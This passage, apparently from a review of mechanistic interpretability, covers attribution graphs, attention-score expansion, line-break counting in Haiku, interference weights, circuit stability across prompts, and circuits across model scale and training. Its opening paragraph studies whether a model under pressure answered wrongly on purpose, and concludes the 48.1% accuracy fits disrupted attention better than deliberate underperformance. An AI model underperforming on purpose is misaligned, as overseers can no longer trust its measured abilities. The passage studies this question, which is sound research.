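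An accuracy of 48.1% on questions with two options is close to guessing. A model that reliably avoided the right answer would score near zero. The result therefore fits two competing signals disrupting the attention mechanism better than a deliberate strategy of answering wrongly. Under the same pressure, the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly.

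### Counting characters across a line

Some links between tokens depend on a running total rather than on any single earlier word. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. Its input contains no character counts, yet by the third line it adapted to every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

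The attribution graph contained features for ranges of the character count, such as 35–55, and others for the width of the previous line. Expanding the attention scores showed that these two kinds interact. Gurnee and colleagues then found that ten of the count features approximate one continuous curve. The average residual vectors for counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. When the researchers replaced the current count with another within those six dimensions, Haiku's line-break prediction changed.

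The curve makes the comparison possible. If the count i and the width k were stored as single numbers, an attention score could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with i instead of peaking near the end of the line. Now suppose, as a simplification, that the model stores them as points on a circle, at angles iθ and kθ. A head's QK matrix can rotate the count forward by a fixed number of characters, ε, before it takes the product:

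score = cos((k − i − ε)θ)

If the angles cover less than half the circle, this is highest when exactly ε characters remain. Haiku's curve is more complicated, but its "boundary heads" work similarly. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

The character count also combines the outputs of several early heads. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly reflects the number of tokens since the break, multiplied by an average length of about four characters and corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. A list of the strongest individual links would represent this poorly, because the count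 comes from many small contributions.

After identifying which heads mattered, Gurnee and colleagues examined what else those heads do. Some also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in a common format for listing changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 without the insertion. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect, and the few that were highly disruptive mostly resembled code or delimiters. The "@@" result is stronger evidence than suppressing the count directly, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict an unusual error in the model's normal operation.

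At four characters per token, even a 150-character line has fewer than 40 tokens, so the study shows accumulation over dozens of positions rather than thousands. Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models, using four other tasks that included tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves where the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity. Tasks that required combining information across positions, or extracting meaning, produced higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

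### The cost of longer prompts

A 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs of positions, since each token can attend to itself and every earlier one. If 100 features are active at each position, each pair of positions has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of features. A single head therefore has about 5 billion feature pairs, and a model can have hundreds of heads. At 10,000 tokens, the number per head rises to about 500 billion.

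Head loadings identify the heads and positions that carried an important edge, so only those attention scores need to be expanded. Expanding one score takes only 10,000 terms, but explaining why a head attended to that position rather than 999 others takes up to 10 million. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that several heads may share a single function, so even a complete list of terms for one head could be misleading.

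An attention score can be described with a few directions instead of thousands of feature pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this for heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, and calculates how much each direction contributes to the score. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) similarly looks for the low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends this into a tracing method that needs only one run of the model and no transcoders or patching.

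Another approach replaces the attention layers with units that are easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces each attention layer with a large set of sparse heads. In a two-layer model with both attention and MLP layers replaced, it recovered the induction circuit, but the model was too limited to show much else. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University used Lorsa to produce the graphs with attention units that Lin and colleagues announced. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting an attention unit shows the query and key features that contributed most to where it attended. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had noted that no one had yet reproduced attention tracing on open models.

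Developers can also retrain a model so that it has fewer links to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each pair of positions in every head a gate that is either open or closed, then trained existing models to keep as few gates open as possible while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, fewer than ten per head in a 64-token text, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks needed as little as a quarter of the heads and a hundredth of the edges. These circuits describe the retrained models, and the originals may route the same information differently. The training texts were also short: 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

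Attention patterns for very long texts are hard even to store. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate that one head's pattern over 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes, so all the patterns in a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would take terabytes. Their algorithm divides the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens. For each block, it repeatedly halves the candidate regions of earlier text and discards those with the lowest attention scores. It then looks for the smallest number of blocks that still lets the model produce the same next two tokens. Its memory use grows in proportion to the text's length rather than to the square of that length.

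Rosser and colleagues removed 97–99% of the attention links on written-out reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens. They removed 90–96% on a test in which the model has to find one planted fact in a text of up to 20,000 tokens. The longest of these texts is far longer than the prompts in most circuit studies but well below the 100,000 tokens the method is meant to handle. The researchers traced the fact's route through the layers only at 1,000 tokens, where it reached the output by two paths.

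These maps show much less than an attribution graph. They leave out the MLP layers and residual connections, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims about the maps. The test is also lenient, since it only requires two output tokens to stay the same. With stronger pruning, the model failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, because the method keeps the same number of blocks for late tokens as for early ones, even though late tokens have more text before them.

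### Tracing answers to retrieved passages

Links across long texts matter in practice when a system retrieves documents and gives them to a model along with a question. The model can answer wrongly even when the documents contain the right information. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B's answers to questions that require combining several passages. They used 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets.

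Each node in the graphs sums the effects of all the features at one token position in a given layer, which keeps the graphs manageable. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections than those for incorrect answers, and their influence was spread more evenly over the tokens. They also showed more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. Qwen 3 8B showed similar differences.

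Harder questions could produce both wrong answers and different graphs, so the differences between graphs don't by themselves show what caused the errors. Prompts that mixed useful and distracting passages provide more specific evidence. In correct answers, the question continued to influence how the model used the passages, but in many wrong ones, the retrieved text increasingly dominated, including passages that matched the question only superficially. Strengthening the question's influence inside the model corrected some of the errors, which supports this explanation.

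Guo and colleagues froze the attention patterns, so their graphs can show that a distracting passage influenced the answer but not why the heads attended to it. Adding up the features also hides what information the passage supplied. Expanding the scores of only the heads that carried the most influence from the distracting passage could help answer both questions with less computation than tracing every pair.

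## From one prompt to many

An attribution graph applies only to the prompt it was built on, but someone who asks how a model adds numbers usually wants an answer that covers every sum. Researchers have looked for such answers by studying the fixed connections between features and by pooling or comparing circuits across many prompts.

### The fixed connections between features

The virtual weight between two features is the strength of their direct link through the residual stream. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues calculate it as an inner product:

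V(s→t) = (Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ) · e_t, for ℓ from the layer of s to the layer just before t

Here d_s,ℓ is the vector that feature s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of feature t. An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. If s writes (2, 1, 0) in total and e_t is (0.5, −0.2, 0.9), the virtual weight is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Apart from rescaling by layer normalisation, this number is the same on every prompt, so a table of all the virtual weights would be a kind of wiring diagram for the replacement model.

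Most of the diagram is hard to read. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, many led to features with no clear relation to games. They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair has some virtual weight between them. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an inner product of about 0.03 in size. Among ten million such vectors, a feature would have an inner product of about 0.17 with at least one other by chance. If the two features never occur together, that large weight never affects the output, so removing it wouldn't reduce the training loss.

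### Correcting for co-activation

One remedy is to take into account how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the source's average activation, giving more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) · E[a_s a_t] ÷ E[a_t]

The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is an average over a large sample of text. These invented connections into one target feature show how the correction works and where it goes wrong:

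| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Related to the target | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Active almost everywhere | 0.02 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Keeps the target switched off | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The unrelated feature correctly drops out. For the game feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible connections, such as one to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature. But a tiny virtual weight can get a high score because its source is active so often, and Ameisen and colleagues saw many cases of this. TWERA also misses inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time and so gets the same score as an irrelevant one. This gap is serious because the features that stop Haiku from saying "I can't answer" work by suppression.

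TWERA also leaves out every link that passes through attention. Including them would require a separate set of weights for each head and each sequence of heads that information can pass through, plus an account of where the heads attend.

### Why addition was easier

Ameisen and colleagues had more success restricting the features than reweighting the connections. They kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from the "_6 + _9" feature found on the prompt 36 + 59 and from one for 7 + 8. The map therefore extends the account of a single sum to others that nobody traced individually.

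Restricting the features works here because it excludes most of the pairs that are never active together. It also helps that researchers can check each feature on every possible sum, which few other tasks allow. Ameisen and colleagues found most of the connections outside addition difficult to understand. There were some exceptions, such as the connections in Haiku from features for specific kinds of harm to features for harmful requests.

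### Interference in a one-layer model

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson became the first to show that particular weights in a trained transformer were interference, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, replacing its MLP layer with a transcoder and writing out all of the about 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, features and logits. These weights are exact because the model has no normalisation.

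For example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output promotes "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w into the logit of token j, it is

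effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. The last factor is close to zero for tokens that the model already considers very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 2 into a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002 on each occurrence. A weight of 1 into a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, about 500 times as much. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score.

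The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and brought "E" up to second place, behind "T". For other features, the size of the weight was only sometimes a good guide. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text led to pieces of Chinese characters, but those of a feature for French word endings led to Arabic script.

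Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed among the moderately effective ones, so effectiveness can't separate them completely. Pruning the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of the loss), and pruning 85% raised it by 0.07. By comparison, the trained model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than random guessing's.

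These results are encouraging for identifying interference, but less so for interpreting the weights that remain. That remaining 15% comes to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about eight million weights for a one-layer model, and removing many at once could have effects that the individual scores don't predict. They doubt that a better score would help much and suspect that the units are wrong. A description in terms of languages or parts of speech, for instance, might need far fewer connections than one in terms of individual tokens.

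### Pooling prompts can hide differences

The other way to get beyond one prompt is to run a discovery method on many prompts and average each connection's score. This assumes the model handles every prompt in the same way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when that assumption is false.

Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to extract separate circuits for addition and entity binding, keeping the top 5% of edges. In the entity-binding task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a particular box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit did almost as badly on addition. They then mixed the two sets of prompts and extracted a single circuit, which scored 0.92 on addition and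 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of those circuits. High faithfulness on a pooled dataset therefore doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism, because one circuit can contain several mechanisms.

Next, they looked for the same problem within single tasks, using 32 variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit with 600 prompts and tested it on 200 new ones. They then tested each circuit on another variant of the same task and compared its faithfulness with that of the variant's own circuit. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

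| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. In Qwen, the circuit for naming the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the model had to name the eighth. Faithfulness fell gradually over the positions in between, so it is hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

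A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also explained sums of two, but the reverse was not true.

### What recurs from prompt to prompt

How consistent a circuit looks also depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 10% of units. They then measured what share of each prompt's circuit was made up of units that appeared in at least half of that task's circuits.

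With attention heads and MLP layers as units, the median share was 88.6%, but the common units were not specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The reason is fairly clear in the Gemma 2 models. Over 93% of the units in these circuits were MLP layers, and the two-billion-parameter model has only 26 of them. A circuit of 23 units, nearly all of them MLP layers, has to include most of those layers whatever the task.

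When the units were individual neurons, the median share fell to 3.9%. These few shared neurons were much more specific to their task, since ablating them damaged that task far more than others, but they covered little of what happened on any one prompt. The coarser circuits were consistent across prompts but not very specific to the task.

Studying only attention heads may be a better compromise. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples of the same task, such as naming a country's capital. Some heads mattered for both kinds of prompt and produced the same output on both, but unrelated tasks often used different heads.

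### Circuit stability and generalisation

If a model uses one procedure for a whole task, it should cope with inputs it hasn't seen. But if it learns a separate procedure for each input length, it must fail at some length, because it can store only a limited number. Sun therefore proposed circuit stability, the average similarity between the circuits for different subtasks, as a sign of how well a model generalises.

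In Sun's main example, addition in Gemma-2-2B, the number of circuit families depends on the similarity threshold. A threshold of 0.6 gives five families, 0.4 gives only one, and a threshold close to 1 gives each of the 64 subtasks its own family. Most of the splitting happens between 0.58 and 0.79, so a threshold slightly stricter than 0.6 would have given many more families.

A second example shows that a more stable circuit isn't always better. Sun tested phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not", "True" and "False", adding parentheses never changes the answer, so a model that has learned this rule should use the same circuit with or without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added parentheses. If an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. Phi-1.5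 again used different circuits for these expressions, but its accuracy stayed steady. Researchers therefore need to know which inputs should share a procedure before they treat a change of circuit as a warning.

Sun also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning increased circuit stability on questions about sports in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But the subtasks compared were made by randomly splitting one dataset into five parts, so, as Sun acknowledges, the comparison measures the variance of the extracted circuits. Reasoning could have made the models more consistent, or it could only have made their circuits easier to estimate.

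### How much the discovery method varies

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variance directly in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. Like the average from an opinion poll, it changes somewhat with a different sample.

When the effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small was measured exactly on each prompt, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. So some of the variation across prompts is real, and EAP's approximation adds more.

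Averaging should reduce this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the uncertainty to about 10% of the mean. That is still enough to reorder edges with similar scores, and a small change in rank can determine whether an edge passes the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues then extracted circuits for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 versions of each dataset made by drawing prompts at random with replacement. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either, was 0.56. It was 0.79 for new datasets of the same general kind and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, which suggests that the choice of prompts can matter more than their wording. However, they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the comparison isn't quite even.

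Changes to the method had larger effects. In one version of Llama, two EAP-IG circuits for choosing a later year had an overlap of only 0.086 when the researchers varied how they averaged the scores and what replaced the ablated activations. But one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the Mary-and-John task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. When circuits match the model this poorly, their instability reveals little about its mechanism.

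Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This is a reasonable check on the edges, but circuits with different edges can still have the same function. Among the variants that Rai and colleagues tested, circuits that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.55 for those that transferred only one way.

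### Circuits with a guarantee

Resampling can also be part of the discovery method. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues delete a random part of the dataset, run an existing discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if it appears in nearly all the runs.

This gives a guarantee for datasets that differ from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions:

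r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear, and the brackets mean rounding down. The default for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. If someone replaces one image, the 60% of runs that delete it can't change. In the worst case, the component disappears from the other 40%, which lowers its share from 95% to 55%, still a majority. With two replacements, both are deleted in only 36% of the runs, so a majority is no longer guaranteed.

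The result holds with 99.9% confidence, and larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, covering up to 59 edits. It assumes that the discovery method stays the same and that the new dataset is close to the old one, so it falls far short of covering a rewrite of all 600 prompts in one of Rai and colleagues' datasets. The guarantee also doesn't show that the components are the right ones, because a discovery method that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would pass.

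Separate tests suggest that these circuits are also better. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits chose the right answer every time on three tasks, with 38–75% fewer edges than the EAP-IG circuits that did equally well. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, certified circuits from the image network ResNet-101 were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. Some of the gain may therefore come from a bias toward the circuit's own class.

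### Different mechanisms or a noisy method

When two sets of prompts give different circuits, the model may handle them differently, or the discovery method may have picked different edges for the same mechanism. These explanations predict different results in several tests:

| Test | If the mechanisms differ | If the method is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Find each circuit again with new prompts of the same kind | Circuits of the same kind match much better than circuits of different kinds | Circuits of the same kind differ just as much |
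| Measure the effects exactly instead of estimating them | The difference remains | The difference shrinks |
| Run each circuit on the other kind of prompt | It fails | It works about as well as on its own kind |
| Ablate the parts found in only one circuit | This mainly harms its own kind of prompt | This harms both kinds about equally |

No single test shows whether a circuit generalizes across prompts. An edge's exact effect can vary because it does the same job more strongly on some prompts than on others. A poor circuit can fail on new prompts because it lacks necessary parts. Circuits can also be redundant: Chen and colleagues found alternative circuits for the same task, with edges distributed differently across the layers. Testing the alternatives on the same prompts can reveal such redundancy.

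The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted had different edges but worked on one another's inputs, which fits the noise explanation. Another reason for caution is that, in Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP, applied to the same task, produced circuits of heads and MLP layers with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

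The evidence for different mechanisms is strongest in the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. Rai and colleagues accounted for chance differences between test prompts, but not for the possibility that another sample of discovery prompts would have produced a different circuit. Another experiment partly addresses this. They grouped prompts by the edges that mattered on each one, without using the variant labels. For all seven pairs, the groups largely separated the two variants. In four of the pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly explained different variants, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, this grouping was not consistently better than a random one.

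A model can use the same attention heads for two prompts but send them different signals, so examining those signals can reveal differences that a list of edges would not show. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, prompts with different structures for the Mary-and-John task formed distinct clusters, in which the heads received systematically different signals for finding the right name. Across languages, the model often reused the same heads but sent them language-specific signals.

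## Model size, architecture and training

Most of the open models in which researchers have traced circuits have fewer than ten billion parameters, and most studies look at a single set of weights. Larger models have many more connections to search. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts the connections from each attention head or MLP layer to each later layer, and reports 2,041 in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. By the same count, a model with 80 layers of 64 heads has about 421,000. Attribution methods such as EAP-IG can score all these connections with little compute, but working out what the highest-scoring ones do is harder.

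### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

An early test of circuit analysis at scale used Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, because smaller versions of the model can't do this. The seven-billion-parameter version picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, but did somewhat better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers. The full model picked the right letter 68% of the time. The researchers examined only how Chinchilla turns the answer it has identified into a letter, not how it identifies that answer.

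They calculated how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four letters. Forty-five components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied in the activations of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter.

Some of these heads, which Lieberum and colleagues called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. To find out how the heads recognise that letter, the researchers compressed the vectors that determine their attention down to three dimensions, which worked as well as the full vectors. They guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second option", in which case the labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A, B, C and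 D with random letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used numbers, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The dimensions apparently represent a mixture of list position and the particular letters A to D. The standard methods found the heads without much trouble, but the researchers could only partly say what the heads represented.

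Later work on large models has mostly traced learned features or neurons. The most detailed results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published. Researchers have also built attribution graphs for open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the largest of which planned ahead on simple grammatical tasks. They have audited individual neurons in open models with more than 30 billion parameters.

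### Grouped-query attention

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of a model's attention layers matters more than its size. In standard attention, each head computes its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. For example, in each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 heads share two sets.

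Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. They ranged from 160 million to seven billion parameters. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance:

| Model | Heads ablated, indirect objects | Heads ablated, induction | Heads ablated, factual recall |
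|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses only facts that every model in the family could recall. Two entries are doubtful. Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task in the first place, and for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper gives eight ablations in its text but one in its table.

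Larger models don't always need more ablations, since Qwen2.5-7B needed far fewer than Pythia-1.4B on induction. The results don't show that grouped-query attention is the reason, because the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could isolate its effect.

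The ablation counts may not be comparable either, because six heads share each set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If each ablation removes a shared set, six ablations could disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that Venkatesh ablated in Pythia-1.4B.

A more serious problem is that the most important head for both indirect objects and factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in the first layer. Ablating one shared set of keys and values there reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts to 1.7%. But every later layer may depend on what the first layer does, so this ablation could break the whole model instead of isolating a circuit for either task. In GPT-2 small, identifying the indirect object takes several successive attention steps, which a single head in the first layer couldn't do alone.

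In Venkatesh's control experiments, ablating heads in other layers did no damage. This shows that the first layer is special, but not that its role is specific to these tasks. A better control would check whether the damaged model can still predict ordinary text. It would also help to replace the head's values with ones from another prompt instead of zeroing them.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model whose heads compute keys and values from a shared compressed vector, and all five of its induction heads are in the same layer. But Gemma-2-2B also uses grouped-query attention, and *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports induction heads in its layers 4, 15, 17 and 22.

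Venkatesh also argues that circuits in models with grouped-query attention are stable, because the same Qwen heads mattered most for easy and hard facts. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, the number of ablations needed rose from 4 to 93 when the set of facts changed. However, a head that the whole model depends on would rank highest for any set of facts. Rai and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also counts against a general claim of stability, since the circuit for naming the first object in a list explained little of how the model named the eighth.

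### Training a model to have smaller circuits

Senthil Kumar trains a model until a chosen behaviour needs fewer connections. Each round removes up to 30% of the remaining connections, starting with the least important, and then trains a small set of added weights so that the connections left reproduce the original model's outputs. If the model gets noticeably worse at the task or at predicting ordinary text, the program undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

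Senthil Kumar tested this on four tasks in eight models with up to four billion parameters. In 30 of 32 cases, the resulting circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Repeating the search without training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model rather than from a better search.

The circuits therefore describe a modified model, but that model seems to work much like the original. Across all the runs, the circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 17 of the circuit's 24 heads were among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unmodified model contained 25 of the 26, but also 36 other heads.

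### The cost of training transcoders

Tracing learned features in a larger model also requires a larger transcoder. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs 136 sets of output vectors (16 + 15 + … + 1). With 65,536 features per layer and vectors of 2,048 numbers, these sets contain about 18 billion parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the model itself.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder of exactly this size with their open-source library. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. Ameisen and colleagues had estimated 210 hours for a transcoder with twice as many features, on a model with about twice as many parameters. CLT-Forge therefore doesn't dramatically reduce the compute needed for training, but it gives researchers outside large companies working software for the task.

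The library divides the features among the chips, so no chip has to hold the whole transcoder. Once few enough features are active on each token, it reads only the output vectors of those features. It can also compress the model's stored activations, which cut storage for this training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The transcoders explained 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs and had replacement scores of about 0.8. Draye and colleagues still consider cross-layer transcoders resource-intensive to train and analyse. Their graphs also still use frozen attention patterns.

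A transcoder also reproduces only the weights it was trained on. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints. Training a transcoder takes 136 chip-hours for a model the size of Llama-3.2-1B, so training one for each of 154 checkpoints would take about 21,000 chip-hours. Attention heads and neurons need no extra training, so they are much easier to follow across checkpoints.

### The same algorithm in different heads

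Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance. At every size, name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the indirect object task, appeared after two to eight billion tokens of training, about when the models learned the task.

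Individual heads often lost their roles later in training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed steady.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect object circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and divided it into three steps. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads that currently performed each step and measured the effect of ablating them as a share of the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed to that step. These shares stayed fairly constant and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, which raises the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's. The same steps also explained much of the larger models' behaviour.

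This is good evidence that the main algorithm persisted, although shares of 50% leave room for other routes that may have changed. Pythia-160M didn't use duplicate-token heads, while other sizes did. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, but the heads and MLP layers in them changed less during training. These results all come from one family of models and from tasks that small models can do. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

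*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject–verb agreement to individual neurons in Pythia-1b and in ten copies of Pythia-410m trained from different random starting weights. The models had to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinet" with "is". Pythia-1b got 99.0% of such pairs right after 2,000 training steps and 94.8% at the end of training, after 143,000 steps.

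Meanwhile, its circuit changed considerably. At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the same neurons stayed involved but gradually switched from working with one of the old heads to working with the new one. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

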